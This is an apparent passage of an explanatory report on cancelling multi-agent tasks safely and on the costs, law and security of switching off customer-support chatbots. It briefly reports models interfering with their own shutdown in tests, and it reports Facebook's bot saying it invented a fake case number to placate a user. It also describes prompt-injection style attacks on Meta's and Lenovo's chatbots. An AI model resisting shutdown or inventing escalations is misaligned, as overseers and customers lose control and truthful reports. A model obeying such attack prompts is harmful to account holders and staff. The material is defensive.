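2. It sends the cancellation to the transfer agent and everything below it.
3. Each part stops at the next safe point, confirms this and reports what it has completed.
4. If a part does not confirm before a deadline, the software ends its process and revokes its credentials.
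5. The software releases the branch's shared locks.
6. It tells the coordinator why the branch stopped and whether to retry the task, reassign it or go on without the result.

This works only if the software records each agent and job, along with its parent, when it starts. The signal arrives faster if the software sends it to each one directly. Suppose the transfer agent, the fraud-check agent and the search each check for a signal every two seconds. If each one passes the signal to the next, the search can run for up to six more seconds. If all three receive the signal directly, it can run for at most two.

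A lock reserves a record, such as a savings account, so that two agents cannot change it at once. If the software never releases a stopped agent's lock, the other agents cannot use the account. If it releases the lock too early, a delayed payment call from the stopped agent could change the account while another agent is working on it. To prevent this, the database can give each new lock a higher number and reject any change that carries an older number.

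Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in some tests, so operators should keep both the stop controls and the record of the agent tree where no agent can change them.

### When the group loses an agent

Whether the coordinator can go on without the result depends on the task. The letter agent cannot confirm a transfer that never happened, but the standing-order agent can finish its work. In many existing systems, losing agents ruins the whole job. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, gave software-development tasks to several systems and randomly terminated some of their agents. The table shows the share of tasks that each system completed when the task was to write a program with a graphical interface:

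| System | No terminations | Random terminations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 66.0% | 0% |
| C+I, with extra agents that look for errors | 68.1% | 4.5% |
| MetaGPT, with a fixed team | 70.5% | 7.4% |
| RTADev, with a fixed team that compares results | 66.3% | 21.9% |
| EvoMAC, with an automatically configured team | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| MA-Mesh, with automatic replacement | 75.3% | 71.1% |

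C+I did badly, even though its designers built it to handle faulty agents, because its extra agents can correct a bad result but cannot replace an agent that has been terminated. In MA-Mesh, the researchers' own system, each agent communicates through a small program called a proxy. If the agent does not respond within a time limit, or its work repeatedly fails the other agents' checks, the proxy requests a new agent for the same role. With these proxies, MetaGPT completed 66.9% of the tasks despite the terminations.

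All the systems compared used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, and the tests assumed that the proxies never failed. A replacement agent can rewrite a program from the beginning without harm, but it can't safely repeat a payment. The results are good evidence that groups need a way to replace lost agents, but they do not show that replacement is safe when the lost agent was changing records.

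*ResMAS* (2026) studied a different fault, in which agents stay in the group but sometimes answer randomly. Groups with more agents and more links between them generally coped better. A stopped agent can cause a similar problem if it leaves a half-finished result. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents typically accept each other's flawed results without question, and the error then spreads to later agents. The coordinator should therefore mark partial results as unfinished or discard them. If the letter agent received only "debit completed", it might tell the customer that her money had arrived.

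### Why a stopped task may start again

Automatically replacing an agent is useful when it has crashed, but dangerous when someone stopped it deliberately. A proxy that checks only whether an agent responds in time cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. If staff stop the transfer agent because it is using the wrong account number, and the coordinator retries failed tasks three times, up to three more agents may attempt the same transfer.

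Application code can also treat a cancellation as a failure. A sample program for OpenAI's agent interface raises an error if the main agent's turn fails or if someone cancels it. If a developer added a rule to retry after every error, the program would restart work that the user had just cancelled.

The stop therefore needs a reason that the coordinator can act on:

| Why the agent stopped | What the coordinator should do |
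|---|---|
| Its server crashed | Retry from the last saved point |
| It was too slow or lacked a tool | Reassign the task to another agent |
| The result is no longer necessary | Go on without it |
| The customer withdrew her request | Drop the task and everything that depends on it |
| Staff suspect it of doing harm | Keep the task stopped until a person has reviewed it |

The coordinator should save this decision in permanent storage under the task's identifier. Otherwise, if the coordinator crashes and restarts, it may find an unfinished transfer in its records and assign it again.

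### Cancellation in two agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), an agent cancels a call to a tool over the web by closing the response stream, and the tool's server must treat any disconnect, even an accidental one, as a cancellation. If the agent and tool communicate through a local channel called stdio, there is no separate stream to close, so the agent's software must send a message with the request's identifier.

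After receiving the cancellation, the server should stop the work, free its resources and send no response, but it may ignore the message if it cannot cancel the request. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) toolkit for Ruby never ends a tool's code by force. According to MCP's *Cancellation*, a long-running tool has to keep checking whether it has been cancelled and exit by itself. A tool without this check will run to the end, though the server will then withhold its response.

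For long jobs, an MCP server can return a task identifier immediately, and the agent's software then asks for the result at intervals. Model Context Protocol (2026) moved these tasks from the core standard to an extension in July 2026. The ordinary cancellation message does not apply to them, so the software has to send a separate request to cancel a task. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge this request but does not require it to stop the work. The task's status may remain "working" and later change to "completed". The rules allow the software to delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, but for a payment, the bank should keep the record and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

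The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for giving work to other agents, including those that other companies run. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. A client can ask a remote agent to cancel a task, but according to the specification, "success is not guaranteed". The remote agent's server returns the task's updated state, or an error if the task has already ended. A client can safely repeat the request, although a server that has already deleted the task may reply that it cannot find it.

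A2A has separate final states for failed and cancelled tasks, so a coordinator can avoid treating a stop as a failure. But the client cannot see the remote agent's tools or internal plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). It therefore cannot check whether the cancellation reached everything that the remote agent started. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* states that clients should expect no more updates on a task after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancelling, so a lack of messages does not show that all the work has stopped. If a payment went through a second after the cancellation, the coordinator might never receive a message about it.

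### Cancellation in two agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop and connects the agents. In the Agno framework, cancelling a team's run also cancels the member that is working, and Agno saves both as cancelled, according to its *Cancel While Member Runs*. Agno also offers cancellation through A2A, but the status "canceled" then confirms only that the framework has received the request. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that the agent may still be working and that A2A cancellation does not support remote agents.

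Eino, a framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, lets an urgent message interrupt an agent. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes two versions. The basic version waits for a safe point and does not automatically cancel nested agents. The other adds a time limit, such as five seconds. If the agent has not reached a safe point by then, Eino immediately cancels it and its nested agents. In both versions, Eino then starts a new turn that includes the urgent message, so the interruption redirects the agent rather than stopping it permanently.

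| Tool | What the documentation promises | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, ordinary call over the web | The server treats a closed stream as a cancellation | That the work stops |
| MCP, long task | The server acknowledges the request | That the work stops or the status becomes "cancelled" |
| A2A | The server returns the task's state or an error | That the remote agent stops |
| Agno | Cancelling a team's run reaches the working member | Through A2A, that "canceled" means the agent has stopped |
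| Eino | Once Eino accepts the interruption, it cancels the current turn | In the basic version, that nested agents stop |

A coordinator that needs proof has to look at the effects. For the bank, this means checking the account records and the list of running processes after every stop.

### A transfer stopped halfway

Suppose staff stop the transfer agent after it has taken the $500 out of the savings account but before it sends the money to the other bank. If both accounts were at the same bank, the developers could prevent this partial transfer by giving the agent a single tool that changes both accounts in one database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Two banks with separate databases usually can't do this, so the software needs three other mechanisms.

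The first is a checkpoint, a saved record of how far the work has got. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an extension for agent frameworks that writes a log entry before each tool call, with the status "pending", and changes it to "completed" or "failed" afterwards. The log is separate from the agent, so a recovery program can still read it after the agent has stopped:

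| Last entry in the log | Where the money is | What the recovery program does |
|---|---|---|
| Debit pending | Unknown; the debit may have gone through | Looks up the debit in the bank's records |
| Debit completed | With neither customer account | Sends the credit, or returns the money to savings |
| Credit pending | Unknown; the credit may have gone through | Asks the other bank about the credit |
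| Credit completed | In the new account | Nothing, unless the transfer was wrong |

A pending entry is ambiguous because the agent may have stopped after the bank carried out the debit but before the log recorded it. If the program repeated the debit, the customer could lose $1,000.

The second mechanism makes repetition safe. The software gives the debit a unique identifier, which the bank's database stores. If the same identifier arrives again, the database returns the first result and leaves the balance alone. The database must store the identifier and change the balance in one step, because if it crashed after changing the balance but before storing the identifier, a repeat would take the money twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several such systems and finds that their guarantees for outside effects all depend on explicit mechanisms with a limited scope. The framework cannot make a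 payment safe to repeat if the other bank ignores the identifier.

If staff want to abandon the transfer, the recovery program should look up the debit without repeating it. Even if the database has no record of the debit, the original call may still arrive, so the program should also set the database to reject any later call with the debit's identifier.

The third mechanism is a compensating action, which reverses the effect of a completed step. Here, it pays the $500 back into the savings account. This does not restore the earlier state exactly, because both entries stay on the customer's statement and another payment may have failed while the money was missing. Compensation can happen without the stopped agent. *SagaLLM* (2025) keeps the inputs, outputs and context of each step so that its recovery software can reverse the step when the original agent is unavailable.

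With RAC, developers can pair each tool with one that reverses it, such as booking and cancelling a flight. The recovery software works backwards through the log, so it reverses later steps before the earlier ones they depend on. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and tokens than recovery methods that rely on a language model. They tested it on failures during a task, not on deliberate stops. After a failure, RAC first retries temporary faults, then looks for an alternative tool, and only then reverses the completed steps. After a deliberate stop, the bank would have to make RAC skip the first two stages, or it might finish the transfer that staff had just stopped.

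RAC also treats a tool with no known reversing tool as having no side effects. If the bank's developers forgot to pair the debit with a refund, the recovery software would not return the $500. The bank should require a reversing tool, or an explicit note that none is necessary, before it lets an agent use any tool. A refund also moves money, so it needs its own permission check, as in *Agent libOS*, which authorises every compensating action separately. If the refund fails, RAC reports the error to the user, and the bank's staff have to return the money by hand.

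## What it costs to disable a chatbot and send users to people

When a company switches off its support chatbot, it pays for extra staff time to answer the questions the chatbot would have resolved. Customers wait longer, and some give up or have to explain their problem twice because nobody passed on their chatbot conversation. Those who ask for help at night, or in a language few of the staff speak, may not get any.

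### How much work a chatbot takes over

The extra work depends mostly on the share of contacts the chatbot resolves, where a contact is one customer's attempt to get help with one problem. If that share is r, switching the chatbot off multiplies the number of contacts that staff have to handle by

1 / (1 − r).

The share of requests that chatbots resolve varies widely by subject. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that New York City cited older research by the consultancy Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. Without the chatbot, staff would handle 1.2 times as many billing disputes and 2.4 times as many returns and cancellations.

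The two percentages probably come from a June 2023 Gartner customer survey, which *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) lists as a source. If so, they are based on customers' reports and predate the current models. They are better evidence that chatbots do worse on disputes than of how much a chatbot resolves today.

Companies often measure containment instead, the share of conversations that never reach a paid employee. Brinsa points out that this counts a customer who gives up and closes the chat as a success. If 700 of 1,000 conversations end without a member of staff but 100 of those customers gave up, containment is 70% and the resolution rate is 60%. To find the resolution rate, a company can check its records to see whether the customer's task was completed and whether the same person asked about the same problem again within a week.

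Other published figures measure neither. The software company Qualtrics surveyed 20,000 people, and nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, according to KIRO 7, a television station in Washington state. In the same report, the head of Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, says AI will eventually play a role in every customer interaction. That role could be as small as asking for an account number before transferring the customer.

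A company can calculate the cost per contact from its own payroll. If a bank employee costs $30 an hour, including overheads, and handles 10 contacts an hour, each contact costs $3. A chatbot conversation of four answers, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, would cost 18 cents at Fable 5's launch prices. If the chatbot resolves 60% of its conversations, the bank pays 30 cents in model fees for each contact resolved, because it also pays for the conversations the chatbot doesn't resolve. The 30 cents excludes software licences and the staff who maintain the chatbot.

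### How the queue grows

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 contacts an hour. The chatbot resolves 600, and 45 staff, who can handle 450 an hour between them, take the other 400. If the bank switches the chatbot off, all 1,000 go to the staff, and the queue grows by 550 an hour, reaching 1,650 people after three hours.

When the chatbot returns, staff again receive 400 new contacts an hour, so they can take only 50 an hour from the queue. They need 33 hours to clear it. In general, the number of hours is

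T × (A − S) / (S − (A − R)),

where T is the number of hours the chatbot was off, A the number of contacts arriving each hour, R the number the chatbot normally resolves and S the number staff can handle. If the bank is open ten hours a day and receives no contacts at other times, a three-hour stop delays customers for more than three working days.

If nobody gives up, customers wait a total of 29,700 hours, more than 90% of it after the chatbot is back. The bank therefore needs extra staff during the recovery as well as during the stop. The recovery is slow because the staff were already working at 89% of capacity. With 50 staff instead of 45, the bank would have 1,500 people waiting after three hours and could clear the queue in 15 hours.

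### What shortens or lengthens the queue

Many customers will give up before anyone answers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer service, quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that group, or 13% of everyone surveyed, said they would wait 11 minutes or more. Respondents were not observed in real queues, and people may behave differently when their card has been stolen, but few customers are likely to stay on the line for several hours.

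If 80% of the 1,650 people give up, 330 are left, and staff can clear the queue in about seven hours. The bank's statistics improve, but the other 1,320 customers still have their problems. If half of them come back and ask for a person, the queue rises to 990. Some customers will phone while keeping their place in the chat, so staff may spend time on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

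Call-backs let customers do something else while they wait and let the bank schedule calls for quieter hours, but they don't reduce the work. At ten an hour, 1,650 calls still take 165 hours of staff time, and more if some people don't pick up.

Extra staff help most if they stay after the chatbot returns. Suppose 20 more people start work at the beginning of the second hour. The queue reaches 1,250 instead of 1,650, and staff then clear it in five hours, at 250 an hour. The extra staff work 140 hours, which costs $4,200 at $30 an hour. To prevent any queue, the bank would need 55 extra people from the first minute. That would cost $4,950 for the three hours, only $750 more, but few companies have 55 trained people available immediately.

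The bank can also invite everyone in the queue to try the restored chatbot without losing their place. If the chatbot resolves its usual 60% of these contacts, 660 people still need a member of staff.

The table compares these cases. Each row changes only one thing about the original example.

| Change | People waiting when the chatbot returns | Hours to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 | 33 |
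| 80% give up and do not return | 330 | 7 |
| 80% give up, and half of them return and ask for a person | 990 | 20 |
| 20 extra staff from the second hour until the queue is gone | 1,250 | 5 |
| Everyone waiting tries the restored chatbot | 1,650, soon falling to 660 | 13 |
| Every contact takes 45 seconds longer | 1,800 | Never, without more staff |

In the last row, staff spend an extra 45 seconds on each contact asking customers to repeat what they told the chatbot. Each contact then takes six minutes and 45 seconds instead of six minutes, so 45 people can handle only 400 an hour. New contacts arrive at the same rate, which leaves staff no time to work through the queue.

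The calculation may also overestimate the time needed to clear the backlog, because the contacts a chatbot resolves are probably simpler than average. If staff can deal with each of them in four minutes, they need about 21 hours instead of 33. A bank can check this by timing staff as they answer a sample of the questions that normally go to the chatbot.

### Nights and other languages

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots can handle many routine questions quickly, cheaply and around the clock, but it also describes customers caught in endless automated replies. If the bank has no night staff and receives 100 contacts an hour for 12 hours, switching off the chatbot leaves 720 customers without an answer they would otherwise have had by morning. Most can wait, but a customer who needs to block a card cannot,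 so the bank needs at least one emergency line that works without the chatbot.

Contacts in a language that only some of the staff speak form a separate queue. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 contacts an hour are in Spanish and four staff members speak it. Those four can handle 40 an hour, so the Spanish queue grows by 40 an hour even if the bank brings in enough English speakers to serve everyone else. Machine translation could help, but a bank that has disabled its language model for security reasons has to check whether the translation service depends on the same model.

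### Switching off only part of the chatbot

A company may not need to disable the whole chatbot. The bank could switch off account actions, such as blocking a card or changing an address, by revoking the credentials of the tools that perform them. It could refuse file uploads, which would keep out instructions hidden in documents. Or it could switch off the language model and keep only scripted menus, where customers press buttons to get prepared answers.

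Suppose that, of the 600 contacts the chatbot resolves each hour, 30 involve a file and 150 others require an account action, and that menus could resolve 240. The effects on the queue are very different:

| What the bank switches off | Contacts resolved without staff, per hour | Contacts for staff, per hour | People waiting after three hours | Hours to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File uploads | 570 | 430 | 0 | 0 |
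| Account actions | 450 | 550 | 300 | 6 |
| The free-text model; menus remain | 240 | 760 | 930 | 19 |
| Everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,650 | 33 |

Refusing uploads has almost no downside here because the staff can take another 30 contacts an hour. The application must also remove earlier uploads from the conversation history. If the bank switches off account actions, some of the 150 customers can make the change themselves in the bank's app, so the queue may be shorter than the table shows.

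Menus are the safest of the three if staff suspect the model itself, because there is no model to manipulate. However, they have to be ready before the incident. A bank that replaced its menus with a chatbot two years ago may find that the prepared answers contain old fees and telephone numbers. Every menu needs a button that leads to a person, so that customers whose problem is not listed can still get help.

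A company can also disable a chatbot for one subject. If Gartner's figures applied to the bank, sending all billing disputes to people would give staff only 20% more billing disputes to handle. The software still has to recognise messages about billing disputes, so this method works better for a subject the chatbot handles badly than for an emergency in which an attacker might disguise the request.

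### What a handoff needs

A handoff transfers a customer's conversation from the chatbot to a member of staff. It works only if the customer gets a real place in the queue, the staff member receives the conversation, and someone involved has the authority to solve the problem.

A case KIRO 7 reported in 2026 shows what can happen without the first of these. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, was having trouble getting paid by Facebook and needed to change his page name to his legal name. Over several days, he exchanged dozens of messages with Facebook's AI support agent and pressed for a call or email from a person. The bot replied that it was escalating the problem and gave him a case number. When he later asked whether it had misled him, it said it had "generated a fake Case ID to play along".

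That answer is weak evidence by itself. It came from the same unreliable bot, in reply to a leading question, and Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to three requests for comment. A ticket might have existed, but Fisk Bennett had no way to check. His page name changed only about a month after the trouble began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that developers optimise chatbots to satisfy users, and an invented ticket number can satisfy them.

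A company can prevent this by keeping case numbers out of the model's hands:

1. The customer presses a button or asks for a person.
2. The application, not the model, creates a ticket in the system that staff use.
3. The ticket system returns a number, and the application shows it in a fixed message with the expected waiting time.
4. The application attaches the conversation, the result of any identity check, and a list of actions that the chatbot has completed or left unfinished.
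5. A member of staff accepts the ticket. The application cancels any answer still running and prevents the chatbot from writing again in that conversation.
6. The ticket stays open until staff or the customer confirm that the problem is solved.

Software can also search the chatbot's text for anything formatted like a case number and block it if the ticket system has no such case. This would not catch a sentence such as "I have told my colleagues", so the bank should also compare the number of promised transfers with the number of tickets.

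In many chatbots, the model hands customers over to a person by calling a tool, so switching off the model also removes that route just when all of them need it. The button for reaching a person therefore has to be part of the application and work without the model. When staff disable the chatbot, the application should also create a ticket for every open conversation before anyone shuts down a server that holds the records.

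Vendors already sell some tools for handing a chatbot's conversations to people. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce's agent can offer to transfer a customer to a person if it hasn't solved the problem within a set time, and that person works in the same console the AI used. Genesys can pass on the full conversation history. These product descriptions do not show how much time staff save. Reading a long conversation takes time, so a short summary may be useful. But a summary can repeat a chatbot's false statement as fact, so staff should be able to open the original text beside it.

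Giving staff the authority to solve customers' problems is harder than giving them software. The National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that people will solve those problems if they have to follow a script or lack the power to act. Transfers between staff also take up staff time. At the bank, if one in eight of the usual 400 contacts an hour has to go to a second person, staff have 450 conversations an hour and no time left for the queue. During an incident, managers can avoid some of these transfers by temporarily letting more staff refund small fees or replace cards, although this makes mistakes and fraud more likely.

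### The right to a person in California

A California law will limit how long large companies can make customers wait to reach a person, starting on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

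During its regular business hours, a company must let customers ask for a person on every platform through which it offers customer service. It must then make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request,
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day.

Once a person has answered, the company must also try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to one hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Companies may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled.

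Under these rules, the bank would have to start offering appointments 12 minutes after the chatbot goes off, when the wait for a newcomer reaches 15 minutes. Its staff handle 450 contacts an hour, so a wait that long means about 113 people are in the queue. If the bank switched off the chatbot for the last three hours of a ten-hour day and restored it overnight, 1,650 people would be left to call the next day. The staff can handle 4,500 contacts in a day and normally receive 4,000, so they could take 500 of these calls. The bank would need about 12 extra people all day to take the other 1,150.

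Missing a deadline does not automatically break the law. A company meets the good faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance. The law also excuses companies that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control or emergencies, including IT outages. It does not specify whether this covers a company that switches off its own chatbot. A bank that did so in response to an attack would have a good argument, but a weaker one if it left the chatbot off for weeks and hired nobody.

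Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other laws, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

Opponents won some changes before the bill passed. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called an earlier version, with a five-minute limit, too rigid. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition of businesses that welcomed the longer limits but still objected to fixed times, which it said could lead to incomplete or inaccurate answers in complex cases and create data security risks. The appointment option answers part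 of this objection, because staff don't have to hurry one customer to reach the next within 15 minutes, but it doesn't help a company with too few staff to keep its appointments.

An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the law that required companies to estimate the waiting time and let customers choose between text, email and telephone. The final law requires neither, but a company sending thousands of people to a queue should do both, because a customer who knows the wait is three hours can choose a call-back instead.

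### New York City's proposal

New York City's consumer protection agency proposed its own rules on 20 October 2026. They cover older telephone menus and scripted chatbots as well as AI, so the bank could not avoid them by using menus instead. A company would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, and offer "a single-step transfer mechanism", such as a button or voice command, that puts them in line for a person. According to Brinsa, customers would also see an estimated wait.

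If no person is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could explain how to get human help later. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) lists options including opening hours, a telephone number, an email address and a message service that states when the company will reply. A bank with its chatbot switched off could therefore comply without answering everyone immediately. If a company offers neither a transfer nor an alternative, the city would presume that the company is treating customers deceptively unless the company proves otherwise.

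The proposal also covers companies that advertise customer service but repeatedly and unreasonably give irrelevant or wrong answers. Steven Fulop, who heads a business association in the city, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. The question is fair, because companies count resolved contacts so differently. The records that companies would have to keep might help answer it. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), these include logs of every covered interaction, kept for three years, and the alternatives offered to customers who wanted a person.

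Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rules would not cover national banks, while the National Law Review treats this as an open question for both national and state-chartered banks.

The rules were still a proposal in late November. The National Law Review dated the public hearing 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the end of the comment period. The city has not set a date for the rules to take effect.

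## Whether disabling a chatbot makes a service safer

Switching off a chatbot closes one route into a company's systems. That makes the service safer if attackers still need that route and the staff who take over are harder to deceive than the chatbot, but neither condition always holds.

### What a shutdown stops

A support chatbot that can read customer records or change accounts offers those abilities to anyone who opens the chat page. If staff disable it, attackers lose this access immediately, even before anyone knows how the attack works. This is the best argument for a full shutdown, because finding a fault can take days, and a hasty filter may block only the version of the attack that staff have seen.

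Meta faced this situation on 31 May 2026. It had introduced an AI support assistant in March because Instagram users who lost access to their accounts had long been unable to reach a person, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Attackers used a VPN to appear near an account's owner, then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attackers set a new password. They took over thousands of accounts, including the old Obama White House account and a senior Space Force official's account.

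Security experts told Reuters that this was prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that gets a model to do something it should not. Meta disagreed, writing in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the support tool had worked as intended but a bug in separate code had kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Disabling the tool closed this route whichever explanation was right.

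If Meta's explanation is correct, however, replacing the chatbot with people would not have been enough. An employee using the same recovery system could also have sent the link to an attacker, unless they compared the addresses themselves. Meta promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Any of those systems with the same fault would have remained vulnerable while the chatbot was off.

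### What a shutdown leaves open

Disabling a chatbot does not stop attackers who already have a password, a reset link or an open session. So on the day Meta disabled the tool, it also cancelled all the reset links issued through the faulty code. It put every account that might have been affected behind a security check, which locked out attackers who had already logged in. Attackers had already read private messages, which Meta could not undo.

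The 2025 attack on Drift bypassed its chatbot. Drift is a marketing product from the software company Salesloft that puts a chatbot on other companies' websites and connects it to their customer databases. To make these connections, it stores OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. According to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach and OAuth Token* (2025), attackers got into Salesloft's account on the code-sharing site GitHub between March and June, then moved to Drift's cloud servers and stole the tokens. The attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases, mostly between 8 and 18 August, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

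Salesloft announced on 2 September, 15 days after the main period of theft ended, that it would take Drift offline. A stolen token works until someone revokes it or it expires, whether or not the chatbot is running. *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline After Customers Suffer* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Salesloft had already paused the connection to Salesforce. That pause did more to stop this theft than the shutdown. Salesloft called the shutdown the fastest way to review the whole application and make it more secure, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025).

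It also took time to find out which connections were at risk. Salesloft first indicated that the attack had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that had only removed the chat window from its website would have left all these connections open.

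### A flaw that spread through the handoff

Sending a chatbot's conversations to people can itself be dangerous, as a flaw in Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, showed in August 2025. Researchers at Cybernews wrote a 400-character prompt that made Lena put malicious web code in its answer. A browser that displayed the answer would send the user's session cookies, the data that keeps someone logged in, to a server the attacker controlled.

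The code stayed in the conversation. When Lena transferred the chat to an employee, the employee's browser ran the code and exposed the employee's cookies too, according to BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. Fisher (2025) explains in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that an attacker could use these cookies to enter the support system without a password and open live chats.

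If Lenovo had disabled Lena and passed every open conversation to staff, it could have delivered the attack to more employees. A company that plans such a handoff should make its staff software display conversations as plain text, so that browsers do not run any code in them. According to Nearshore Americas' *Lenovo Fixes CX Chatbot After it was Found leaking Sensitive Data*, Lenovo confirmed and fixed the weakness, apparently without taking Lena offline.

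### How quickly companies acted

The table also includes an earlier case that involved no intrusion. In January 2024, parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed a system update and disabled the AI part of its chat. This solved the whole problem because the only harm was in the chatbot's text.

| Case | Trigger | Time to switch off | What the company disabled | What users were left with | Return to service |
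|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPD, January 2024 | Offensive answers after an update | Immediately, according to DPD | The AI part of the chat | Human customer service | No date announced |
| Lenovo, August 2025 | Researchers demonstrated a flaw | No known shutdown | Apparently nothing | The repaired chatbot | Not applicable |
| Salesloft Drift, September 2025 | Theft of tokens | Announced 15 days after the main thefts | All of Drift, including the chatbot on customers' sites | No Drift chatbot | Repairs continued in mid-September |
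| Meta, May 2026 | Hijacked Instagram accounts | The day Meta discovered the attack | The AI account-recovery tool | A security check and instructions to reset passwords | After a repair; Meta's letter gave no date |

Meta switched off its tool quickly once it knew about the attack, but the first unauthorised access may have come on 17 April, 44 days before the discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). If so, at least 97% of the time in which attackers could use the flaw had passed before Meta knew to switch the tool off. A faster shutdown would have saved at most a day.

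Meta notified 20,225 people, an average of about 19 accounts an hour over the 44 days. The rate probably varied a great deal. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, so many of the hijackings may have come in the last few days. The total is an upper limit because, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* points out, some of the people who reset their passwords this way may have been the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a larger New York Times figure of about 34,000, which also includes people who were affected in other ways.

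Meta could have caught the attack sooner by counting reset links sent to addresses that were not on file. There should have been none, so the first one could have set off an alarm. For a bank, such an alarm is probably more useful than a faster way to disable the chatbot.

The shutdown ended the attack through the tool, but *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) says that some people reported hacks still going on days later. They may have been seeing the effects of earlier hijackings. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that the security researcher Jane Wong, a former Meta employee, recovered her account in five to ten minutes, while other victims said they could not reach a person. Meta had built the tool to make up for a lack of human support, so it had few people to send users to when it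 switched the tool off.

### When attackers target the staff

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick chatbots just as they trick human support employees. Three cases that became public in 2025 show how expensive it can be when attackers trick the humans.

The cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, in July 2025. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a caller posing as an employee asked for new login details, and that Cognizant's staff provided them without checking who was calling. It also alleges that the staff reset the caller's multi-factor authentication, the proof of identity a user needs in addition to a password. Clorox claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant disputes the claim and says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which did not include managing cybersecurity.

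The British retailer Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after an attack in April 2025. It estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. Press reports suggested that a help desk run by Tata Consultancy Services was involved, but the company denied that attackers had compromised its own systems.

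Criminals bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They then used the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them money. Coinbase reported that the theft affected 69,461 people and estimated that repairs and repayments would cost $180 million to $400 million. It refused to pay a $20 million ransom. The workers could not access passwords or the private keys that control customers' money.

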